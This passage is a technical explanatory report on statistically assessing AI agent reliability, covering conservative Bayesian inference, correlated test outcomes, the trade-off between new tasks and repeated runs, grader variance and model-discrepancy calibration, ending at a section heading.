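If tests alone can't support a claim, an assessor has to use other knowledge of the system, such as how its developers built it and how its predecessors performed. Since experts can rarely supply a full prior, Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the assessor state only what the evidence supports, consider every prior consistent with that statement, and use the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Statisticians call this conservative Bayesian inference.

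*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the basic version, in which the assessor gives a single number, θ, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than some very low level ε. The assessor wants to test the looser claim that the failure rate is no higher than b. The worst prior then follows in two steps.

- Of all the failure rates up to ε, ε itself is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts the whole of θ there.
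- Of all the failure rates above b, one just above b is the most likely to produce a clean record, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there.

Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence in the claim after n tests without a failure:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose ε is 1 in 100,000, b is 1 in 10,000, and the assessor wants 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. Each clean test multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − b), or about 1.00009. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence (even odds) must raise the odds 19-fold, which takes about 32,700 tests. One who starts at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) must raise them only about 2.1-fold, which takes about 8,300 tests.

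| Prior confidence (θ) that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

Evidence that justifies moving from 50% to 90% therefore replaces about 24,400 tests. If a test costs a dollar, the company should be willing to pay up to $24,400 for such evidence.

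That condition is hard to meet. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded on every one of k earlier projects. Someone who began with no idea how often the method works should put the chance of success on the next project at (k + 1)/(k + 2). This is 50% with no earlier projects, and eight successes in eight projects raise it to 90%. Success here means a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and showing that for a single product at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean tasks. The evidence therefore requires little new testing only if each earlier product has already completed about that many tasks under observation. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

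The method is conservative only in a limited sense. The worst prior isn't what the assessor believes, and it is the worst for only one claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a different claim about the same software, such as that it will survive the next 1,000 tasks, generally has a different worst prior. The method is also cautious only about what the assessor leaves open, and the basic version assumes that the tests are independent.

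### When clean results lower confidence

Salako and Zhao extend the method to an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. They use a statistical model that Klotz published in 1973, whose two unknowns are the failure rate and the probability that the agent fails a task after failing the one before. If the two are equal, the outcomes are independent. If the second is higher, the outcomes are positively dependent, so both failures and successes come in runs. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first.

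An all-or-nothing agent with a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.9999 of passing any number of tests, because if it passes the first, it passes them all. No real agent behaves quite like this, but Salako and Zhao describe ordinary reasons why an unreliable system could show no failures in testing. The tasks may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the kind the system fails on, or the grader may miss the failures.

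In the paper's baseline example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between outcomes, the worst prior includes only three kinds of agent: a good one that fails once in 100,000 tasks, a bad one that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 with independent outcomes, and one with the same failure rate as the bad one that either fails every task or passes every task. The table shows the probability of each kind as failure-free tests accumulate, calculated with the paper's formula.

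| Clean tests | Good agent (confidence in the claim) | Bad, independent | Bad, all-or-nothing | Confidence in the claim if independence is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 88% |
| 36,000 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 85% | under 0.1% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 300,000 | 43% | under 0.1% | 57% | over 99.9% |

At first, confidence in the claim rises, mainly because the clean results make the bad agent with independent outcomes less likely, since it would probably have failed by now. By about 36,000 tests that agent is almost ruled out, leaving mainly the good agent and the all-or-nothing one. After that, every clean result makes the all-or-nothing agent more likely relative to the good one, because even the good agent should fail eventually. The good agent would get through 100,000 tasks without a failure only 37% of the time, and through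 300,000 only 5% of the time, while the all-or-nothing agent would nearly always do so. Confidence in the claim peaks at about 90% and never reaches the 95% target.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's cases, a system passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor's prior confidence again concerns a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% prior probability of positive dependence, they can claim only that it is below 1 in 10, a bound about 2,100 times higher. The test results make the all-or-nothing explanation nearly three times as likely relative to the good system, which leaves its probability above the 1% that a 99% claim allows.

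The assessor loses confidence in an agent that keeps passing partly because, under the worst prior, a good agent is only just good. If the assessor had reason to think that the failure rate might be closer to one in a billion, clean results would count in the agent's favour for much longer. But the decline doesn't depend on that assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* gives the assessor a full prior over failure rates and a 5% doubt in each direction, and worst-case confidence still rises, peaks and falls towards zero.

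Confidence falls in this way whenever the assessor allows for some positive dependence and rules out a system that never fails. If the assessor allows for a perfect system, confidence levels off instead, because a perfect system is at least as likely as an all-or-nothing one to produce any number of clean results. An assessor who was 75% sure that a system was perfect and gave 5% to positive dependence would approach 94% confidence, and would need another kind of evidence to go higher. Allowing for negative dependence, where successes and failures tend to alternate, makes almost no difference to the confidence gained from a clean record.

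Confidence eventually falls unless the assessor starts out certain, but higher prior confidence makes it more likely to reach the target first. With the same failure rates as in the table, an assessor who starts at 50% can reach 95% only if the probability of positive dependence is below about 1.3%. The limit is about 2.3% for an assessor who starts at 75% and about 3.2% for one who starts at 90%. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to gather enough other evidence before starting a long test, which may otherwise be futile.

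Checking the tests can therefore be worth more than running any number of extra ones. At 75% prior confidence and 5% doubt, the company can't reach its target. If it lowered the doubt to 1%, about 24,400 clean tests would be enough, compared with 20,500 if there were no doubt. It could lower the doubt by planting known failures among the transcripts to see whether the grader catches them, and by checking that the tasks include kinds that earlier versions of the agent have failed. Even then, far more clean results would eventually reduce confidence again, in the worst case to below 95% after about 137,000.

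### What a failure does to the requirement

A failure among many successes raises the estimated failure rate, but it also shows that the test can produce a failure and the grader can register one. It rules out the all-or-nothing agent, which would have failed every time. Weaker forms of dependence remain possible, but a long run of successes after the failure is evidence against them too. Salako and Zhao find that worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, so a claim about a system with a few early failures can end up better supported than a claim about one with none.

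This requires a longer test. In the example of self-driving cars, the aim is to show no more than one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the record of human drivers in the United States. Each additional failure adds substantially to the mileage needed, and failures in a row add more than isolated ones. But if the few failures are isolated, and the assessor had thought positive dependence at least as probable as a very reliable car, worst-case confidence in the claim is zero no matter how many miles without a failure follow.

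Salako and Muhammad calculate how many more tests are needed after a failure, assuming the tests are independent. The claim to be supported is that the software has a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands without failing. They compare a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, with the worst of the priors required to match it only at failure rates of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

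| Failures observed | Total tests needed, uniform prior | Total tests needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Under the uniform prior, each failure adds about 4,600 tests to the number required. Under the worst prior, the number required with no failures is ten times as high, the first failure adds about 5,500 tests, and the second adds about 23,400. Much of the gap arises because the assessor has specified so little about the failure rate. Both priors give only a 0.01% chance to a rate below 1 in 10,000, so the worst prior starts with almost no support for a low rate.

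A single failure can also make the claim permanently impossible to support. Suppose the assessor had stated a probability for failure rates below 3 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. After any failure, the worst prior would let the failure rate stay at 3 in 10,000 however many successes followed. At that rate, the system has only a 98.6% chance of handling the next 46 demands, so no amount of further testing could support 99%. Anyone who uses this method should therefore work out, before the first test, what would happen after one failure.

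Littlewood and Wright argued in 1997, as Salako and Muhammad recall, that after a fault is repaired it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. Under the uniform prior, a company whose agent failed on the last of 4,602 tests would then need about 4,600 more, much the same as if it had started again. The two methods differ more when the failure comes early. If the agent failed on its tenth test, starting again would bring the total to 4,612, while keeping the failure in the record would bring it to 9,229.

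### How far the premises hold for AI systems

All of these calculations need a stated distribution of tasks, and a company that automates an existing job often has one. The refund company can sample from past requests, although customers may ask for different things once they know they are dealing with an agent. A developer of a general-purpose assistant has much less evidence about which tasks users will bring. Past frequencies are also of little use for predicting the tasks an attacker will choose, because an attacker looks for tasks on which the system fails.

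*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much the mix of test cases matters. The classifier scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, its true accuracy is 90.7%, which testers could calculate by reweighting the results from either set. Reweighting helps much less when no test has failed, because a group that the testers barely sampled may still have a high failure rate. Ten clean results on two-currency refunds, for example, are compatible with a failure rate of 26% on such refunds. Wiesbrock therefore wants testers to model how often each condition occurs in use and draw their test cases from that model. The method suits tasks such as detecting obstacles on a railway, where engineers can list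 the conditions and estimate their frequencies.

The company can easily keep the agent unchanged during the test, because 100 copies can finish 30,000 one-minute tasks in five hours. It is harder to keep the same version in service for the million tasks that the claim covers, and the agent must also behave in use as it does in tests.

The most doubtful premise is that credible prior evidence exists. For conventional safety software, the strongest evidence often supports the belief that a program contains no relevant faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and careful development support this belief but do little to show whether a faulty program fails once in 10,000 demands or once in a million. This reasoning fits a reactor shutdown system simple enough to be fault-free. Salako and Zhao don't think it fits self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning,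 and it surely doesn't fit an agent built on a language model either. An assessor of such an agent therefore can't rely on the one kind of prior belief that stops failure-free tests from eventually lowering confidence.

The remaining evidence is the record of earlier versions. A company that updates its agent often could count how many versions met the stricter standard in service. If eight out of eight did, the company could justify starting with 90% confidence that the next version would too, provided it was similar enough. A company with no such record may have no good reason to start above 50%. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 tasks with 95% confidence, it would need about 32,700 clean tests if it could rule out positive dependence, and about 42,000 if it put the probability of dependence at 1%. If it put that probability at 2%, no number of clean tests would be enough.

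## Dividing a test budget between new tasks and repeated runs

To claim that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator needs about 30,000 different tasks, and someone has to write and solve each one. Agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, so evaluators may run each task several times instead. Repeating a task takes less work than writing a new one, but it usually adds less information, and sometimes almost none.

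### Why scores vary

An AI system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because its language model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three language models in two agent frameworks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at zero, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each set of ten runs, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at zero temperature, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change which word the model picks. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and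 then tried different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. If it had contained 500 other problems of the same kind, an agent would have scored a little higher or lower, even if its result on each one never changed between runs.

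### Splitting the variance

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the evaluator runs each one R times. Task i has its own probability of success, p_i. Two quantities then determine how much the score varies:

- σ_b² is the variance of p_i between tasks, which is large if some tasks are much harder than others.
- μ_w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the variance of a single run within a task. It is large if the system often passes a task on one run and fails it on another.

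Averaging R runs of a task divides the variance within it by R. By the law of total variance, the average result on a randomly chosen task therefore has variance σ_b² + μ_w/R. Averaging over N independent tasks divides this by N:

Var(score) = (1/N)(σ_b² + μ_w/R)

New tasks shrink both terms, while repeated runs shrink only the second. With unlimited runs, the variance falls from (σ_b² + μ_w)/N to σ_b²/N, so repetition can reduce it by at most a factor of

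1 + μ_w/σ_b²

This factor is the most by which repeated runs can reduce the variance. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so a factor of 4 would mean that repetition can at best halve the interval.

An agent's score doesn't reveal the ceiling on how much repeated runs can help. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time might have a 60% chance on every task, so that σ_b² is zero and a repeated run is as useful as a new task. Or it might always pass 60% of the tasks and always fail the rest, so that μ_w is zero and a repeated run adds nothing. NIST found a milder version of this contrast in two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions about small tables more consistently than those about whether an argument was valid, so repetition would help more with the argument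 questions.

### What repetition gains in practice

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for 16 AI systems on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site whose hidden tests marked the answers. They ran every system five times on every problem with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. With the more detailed prompt, the ceiling had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across the 14 systems with comparable settings. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median system and by 23% at most. The gain is small because, on average, a system gave the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems.

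The table applies the formula to one of these systems, GPT-4.1, which had a success rate of 59.6%, a σ_b² of 0.188 and a μ_w of 0.055. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Test design | Total runs | Margin of error for all similar problems | Margin of error for these exact problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, 1 run each | 99 | ±9.7 points | ±4.6 points |
| 99 problems, 5 runs each | 495 | ±8.8 points | ±2.1 points |
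| 99 problems, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±8.5 points | 0 |
| 495 problems, 1 run each | 495 | ±4.3 points | ±2.1 points |

Running 99 problems five times each takes as much computing as running 495 problems once, but the margin of error is about twice as large when you use the results to estimate performance on similar problems.

### Which tasks the score is about

The last column of the table is for someone who cares only about the problems in the benchmark. For that person, σ_b² describes how much the problems differ in difficulty but contributes no error, because they aren't generalising to other problems. The variance of the score is then μ_w/(NR), which enough repeated runs can bring as close to zero as needed. A limited set of tasks therefore creates epistemic uncertainty only if the claim is about a wider population of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025)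 gives two examples where the fixed set is the right target: a driving theory test whose questions are public, and a famous open problem that someone wants solved. The refund company does need to generalise, because it wants to know about requests that customers haven't sent yet.

Evaluators who ignore this choice can make their error bars too narrow or too wide. Zhou and colleagues found that treating 495 runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Intervals suited to new problems did not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at 95% confidence, or any two of the top three. NIST notes that two AI systems may differ significantly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider population of similar questions.

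Some published error bars cover only a fixed set of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated runs of those tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that these intervals separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, and that intervals that also allow for the choice of tasks and for differences between agent frameworks separate none. Many papers report no interval. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited papers that used a language model to grade other AI systems. Only about a fifth stated whether they had repeated the evaluation, and between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on who coded the papers.

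### The cheapest number of runs

If new tasks cost no more than repeated runs, the evaluator should run every task once and spend the whole budget on variety. Usually they cost more. Let c_p be the cost of adding a task and c_g the cost of one run. A budget B then pays for N = B/(c_p + R c_g) tasks, and substituting this into the variance formula gives

Var(score) = (c_p + R c_g)(σ_b² + μ_w/R) / B

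Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term that grows with the number of runs, R c_g σ_b², and one that shrinks, c_p μ_w/R. The variance is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best number of runs per task:

R* = √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

Suppose the refund company pays $25 to write and check a new task and $1 to run it. Suppose also that μ_w/σ_b² is 0.28, the ratio of the median values that Zhou and colleagues measured. Then R* = √(0.28 × 25), or about 2.6. With $14,000, the company could run 500 tasks three times each. Running 538 tasks once would make the interval only about 4% wider, and running 400 tasks ten times would make it about 8% wider, so the company doesn't need to know its costs precisely. At this ratio, a second run of each task is worthwhile only if a new task costs more than about seven times as much as a run.

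Evaluators also need to repeat some tasks to estimate how the variance divides between σ_b² and μ_w. Without that split, they can't calculate the ceiling or the margin of error for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, but this gives only a rough estimate. When they estimated the ceiling from half of the problems and checked it on the other half, the average error was about 0.2, which is large when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1.

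### When repetition is worth more

The low ceilings come from one benchmark at one temperature, 0.3. A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would probably raise μ_w. Zhou and colleagues also tested single answers to programming problems, where chance affects results less than in long tasks in which an agent searches the web or uses other tools.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems with web search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may need many steps and several tools, and ran each question 64 times. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of a single run's variance that comes from differences between tasks. The ceiling is 1 divided by this share. For GPT-5 on the easiest questions, the correlation was 0.774 and the ceiling about 1.3, much as on the programming problems. For GPT-4o on the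 hardest, the correlation was 0.304 and the ceiling about 3.3, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by up to 45%. That case is somewhat extreme, since GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the 26 hardest questions right, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume the ceiling for one system and benchmark applies to another.

Even so, Mustahsan and colleagues advise using more tasks before more runs. If the total number of runs, NR, is fixed, the term μ_w/(NR) stays the same however the evaluator divides them, while σ_b²/N falls with every new task. Repeating runs becomes the best use of the remaining budget only when there are no new tasks left.

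Repeating runs can also help much more when an evaluator compares two AI systems on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar systems, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task. The randomness of individual runs doesn't cancel, and Wang found that across many benchmarks it usually contributed more to the error of a comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two systems near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the evaluator runs each question once and ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. Comparing the systems question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

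Temperature affects this result too. On another programming benchmark, Wang found that most of the noise came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures. Zhou and colleagues compared their systems problem by problem, with five runs of each, and still couldn't distinguish most systems from those ranked next to them. They used a low temperature, so adding problems would probably have helped more than adding runs. At a higher temperature, the refund company might sensibly use many new tasks to estimate its agent's failure rate, but many repeated runs to choose between two versions of the agent.

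### Graders and prompt wordings

The formula assumes that the grader is always right and that the evaluator uses one prompt. If the grader is a language model, its verdict may depend on which model it is and how the evaluator words the instructions. Generalizability theory, developed for educational tests, handles such sources of error together. In a generalizability study, the evaluator runs a pilot that combines several tasks, wordings, graders and repeated runs, then estimates how much variance each source contributes. A decision study then predicts the error of designs that nobody has run. It divides each source's variance by the number of tasks, wordings, graders or runs in the design, so adding tasks does not reduce the variance from using a single grader.

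Messing applied this method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests whether chatbots give harmful replies. Three AI graders rated 141 replies from four chatbots, using up to five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Differences between replies within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, graders' disagreements over particular replies 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wordings 12.4%. The wording on its own and repetition each contributed less than 0.5%. Three graders are too few to measure the variation among graders precisely, but when Messing left out any one grader, the terms involving graders still made up 68% to 83% of the variance.

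Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to all five wordings and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times the original but cut the standard error by only about another 5%. Without spending more, an evaluator could still cut the standard error by 9% by having more graders rate fewer replies.

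The best division was different for MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so it needs no AI graders. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording less than 3%. Messing compared three ways of spending the same budget: asking each question three times, asking as many questions as possible once, and following the decision study, which added new questions until all 200 had been used, then new wordings. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the decision study's design. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out. Its error then stopped falling and was eventually about twice that of the decision study's design. The gain from adding wordings seems to concern accuracy on the 200 available questions, since new wordings can't make up for a small sample of questions.

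Anand shows why one grader can limit an evaluation however many tasks it has. Graders differ in how highly they rate particular AI systems, and a grader that favours one system will go on favouring it on new tasks. Reliability here means the share of variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one grader and unlimited tasks, it can rise no higher than

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

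where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance from graders' differing opinions of particular systems. From 350,000 judgments, Anand estimated this limit for four sets of tasks. With six current graders to choose from, it was 0.798 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, just under the conventional standard of 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions took five graders. The other three sets cleared the standard with one, given enough tasks.

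Changing the question can help more than adding graders. When Anand asked graders which of two answers was better, instead of asking for a score, the limit rose to 0.986, although with only 11 systems. But the comparison introduced an order effect, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this by showing every pair in both orders.

Asking the same grader again helps much less than adding a different one. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of answers from each of three AI systems to 120 questions about office documents, and had the same panel of three graders mark each set three times. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large between sets of answers as between markings of the same set. They therefore recommend collecting new answers instead of having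 the same panel mark old ones again. But because they used the same panel throughout, they couldn't measure how much the scores would change with a different one, and any two of the three graders reached the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of the points they marked.

Setting an AI grader's temperature to zero makes its verdicts look more reliable than they are. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked AI graders to choose between pairs of answers using 48 wordings of the instructions. When they lowered the temperature of one grader, Qwen, from one to zero, repeated verdicts almost always agreed, but the effect of the wording rose nearly fivefold. At a high temperature, a wording that slightly favours one answer makes the grader choose it slightly more often, but at zero the grader may choose it every time. An evaluator who repeats one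 wording at zero temperature would therefore see almost perfect agreement and miss the error caused by the wording.

Grading the same answer repeatedly is more useful when each score matters, for example if the refund company wants to choose the worst conversations for a person to review. A grader's scores vary more for some answers than for others. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes grading every answer a few times, then using the remaining calls on the answers whose scores vary most. In the paper's experiments, this achieved the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls.

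These formulas don't account for whether the tasks measure the right thing. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech, so its results could be precise but incomplete. The refund company has the same problem if its task pool contains no two-currency requests, because its estimate of σ_b², and therefore its margin of error, would not reflect them.

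## Why more data does not correct a wrong model

A well-designed test can give the refund company a narrow margin of error around the wrong failure rate. If the task pool or the grader has a fault, each new batch of tests repeats it. The average estimate, over many repetitions of the whole test, then differs from the true value by an amount that statisticians call bias. For n independent tests,

mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

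where "variance" means the variance of a single test result. The second term comes from sampling error, which shrinks as the company runs more tests of the same kind. The first term doesn't depend on n. It comes from specification error, the part of the error that remains however many such tests the company runs, because its assessment model is wrong.

### When bias overtakes sampling error

Suppose the agent fails on 5% of test tasks but on 6% of real requests, so the tests have a bias of one percentage point. A single result has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the failure rate measured over n tests has a variance of 0.0475/n. This equals the squared bias, 0.01² or 0.0001, when n is 475.

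| Tests | Standard error | Typical total error (root mean square) | Share of squared error from bias | Chance that a 95% interval contains the true 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 2.4 points | 17% | 93% |
| 475 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 50% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 68% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 95% | under 1% |

After 10,000 tests, the company would report a failure rate of about 5%, give or take 0.4 points, and the true rate would almost certainly fall outside that range. With 100 tests, its estimate would be less accurate on average, but its range would nearly always include the true rate. Halving the bias after 475 tests would reduce the total error as much as running 1,425 more tests.

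Sampling error shrinks to the size of the bias after p(1 − p)/bias² tests, where p is the failure rate in the tests, so a bias half as large takes four times as many tests. When failures are rare, the two are equal after about 1/r² failures, where r is the bias divided by the measured failure rate. If the bias is one fifth of the measured rate, that is about 25 failures, or around 250,000 tests if the agent fails one test in 10,000. If the real failure rate is double the measured one, they are equal after about one failure.

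A company that knew the bias in its estimate could subtract it. Usually it knows neither the size nor the direction of the bias, and more results from the same test won't reveal either.

### The simple machine

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) illustrates the problem with a machine that turns effort into work. In theory, the work equals the effort multiplied by an efficiency of 0.65. Friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x) for an effort of x, which is 17% below the theoretical value when x is 4. An analyst who ignores friction fits a straight line through the origin and takes its slope as the efficiency. The table gives the estimates for three ranges of effort, with standard deviations in brackets.

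| Observations | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, going from 11 observations to 91 hardly changes the estimate but more than halves its standard deviation, so the true value goes from 3 standard deviations away to 6.6. One estimate in the table, 0.656, is nearly right only by luck, and more data from the same range lower it towards 0.605.

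The limits differ because the fitted slope is an average of work per unit of effort over the range, weighted towards high efforts, where friction is worst. The line therefore fits the range it came from but gives wrong predictions outside it. With the slope of 0.571, the analyst would predict 3.43 units of work at an effort of 6, but the machine produces 3.00. O'Hagan argues that the same thing happens with any wrong model, and that it is harder to see in complicated models.

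### An explicit discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a remedy that engineers and scientists still use. They add a term for the model's own error:

observation = model's prediction + discrepancy + measurement noise

For the machine, the discrepancy is an unknown curve δ(x), the gap between the straight line and reality at each effort. The analyst gives the curve a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves. The usual version centres on zero and assumes the discrepancy is similar at similar efforts. The analyst then uses the data to update the estimates of the efficiency and the curve together.

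This corrects predictions within the range of the data. In O'Hagan's example, the prediction at an effort of 1.5 is accurate and improves with more observations. Tuo and Wu (2017) prove in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* that, under certain conditions, such predictions converge on the real response.

In O'Hagan's example, the estimated distribution of the efficiency becomes much wider, which better reflects the uncertainty, but it still misses the true value of 0.65, and extra data don't narrow it. Extra data from efforts up to 4 don't improve the prediction at an effort of 6 either. The interval there is wide enough to be acceptable, but predictions get worse at higher efforts.

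Both failures occur because the data determine only the sum of the model's prediction and the discrepancy, not how it divides between them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. At an effort of 3, the machine produces 1.70 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 predicts 1.95 and needs a discrepancy of −0.25 to match, while an efficiency of 0.50 predicts 1.50 and needs +0.20. The same is true at every effort, so even with unlimited observations, any efficiency will fit the data perfectly with a suitable discrepancy curve.

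The company's problem has the same form. Its measured failure rate is the failure rate in real use plus a discrepancy. A measured 5% could mean a real rate of 5% with no discrepancy, or a real rate of 6% with a discrepancy of minus one point. If the company only wanted to predict results on more tasks from the same pool, it wouldn't need to know which.

The prior determines the split because the data can't. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) calls the prior on the discrepancy a "permanent fixture" in the estimate, since two analysts with different priors can disagree however much data they share. Plumlee gives the example of a model of a falling ball that leaves out air resistance. The true starting velocity is −1 and the true acceleration due to gravity is 10, but over the first second the model fits better with −1.5 and 6.

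Plumlee's solution is to define the parameter as the value that brings the model closest to reality by a chosen measure, and to prevent the discrepancy from imitating the effect of changing the parameter. This gives the parameter a single value, but not necessarily the physical one. For the simple machine, with efforts from 0.1 to 4 and squared error as the measure, the value would be 0.565, which is sensible as the slope of the best straight line but wrong as the machine's efficiency. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists other proposals, including fitting the model and the discrepancy in separate stages and using physical knowledge to shape the prior.

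### Using knowledge about the discrepancy

Physical knowledge can recover the true efficiency of the simple machine. An engineer who has never measured the friction still knows that it causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises. O'Hagan therefore constrains the discrepancy curve to be zero and flat at zero effort and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An efficiency of 0.565 no longer works, because it predicts an output of 0.565 units at an effort of 1, where the machine produces 0.619. The discrepancy would have to be positive there, but friction can only make it negative. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the machine in detail and found the true value only when they used realistic priors of this kind.

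Knowledge of where a model is wrong can be useful even if it is fairly vague. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (Jaiswal, Shen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a ball dropped from a tower and fitted a model without air resistance to its height, speed and acceleration. The paper assumed only that the model is more reliable early in the fall, when the ball is slow. The estimated ranges included the true values and narrowed with each added type of measurement. Under the stronger assumption that the model is exactly right at the start, the estimates nearly matched the true values.

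Without a discrepancy term, each new type of measurement made the estimates more precise, but they stayed wrong. In a second test, on simulated collisions of gold nuclei, the fit without the term overestimated a measure of the fluid's viscosity by about 40%, with little estimated uncertainty. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends using several outputs or operating conditions to separate parameters from discrepancy, but these results suggest that this variety helps only if the model includes a discrepancy term.

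In both tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, the stated knowledge was true because the researchers had created the data. A false constraint could push the estimate away from the truth. Analysts can't avoid this risk by choosing another calibration method. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) finds that every method needs some assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate the parameters accurately.

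The refund company could use similar knowledge about its grader. If the grader sometimes misses a failure but never marks a success as a failure, a measured failure rate of 5% understates the true rate, apart from sampling error. If an audit also shows that the grader misses between 10% and 30% of failures, the corrected rate is between 5.6% and 7.1%. Auditing more transcripts would narrow that range, but running more tests with the same grader wouldn't.

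### Bias that looks like noise

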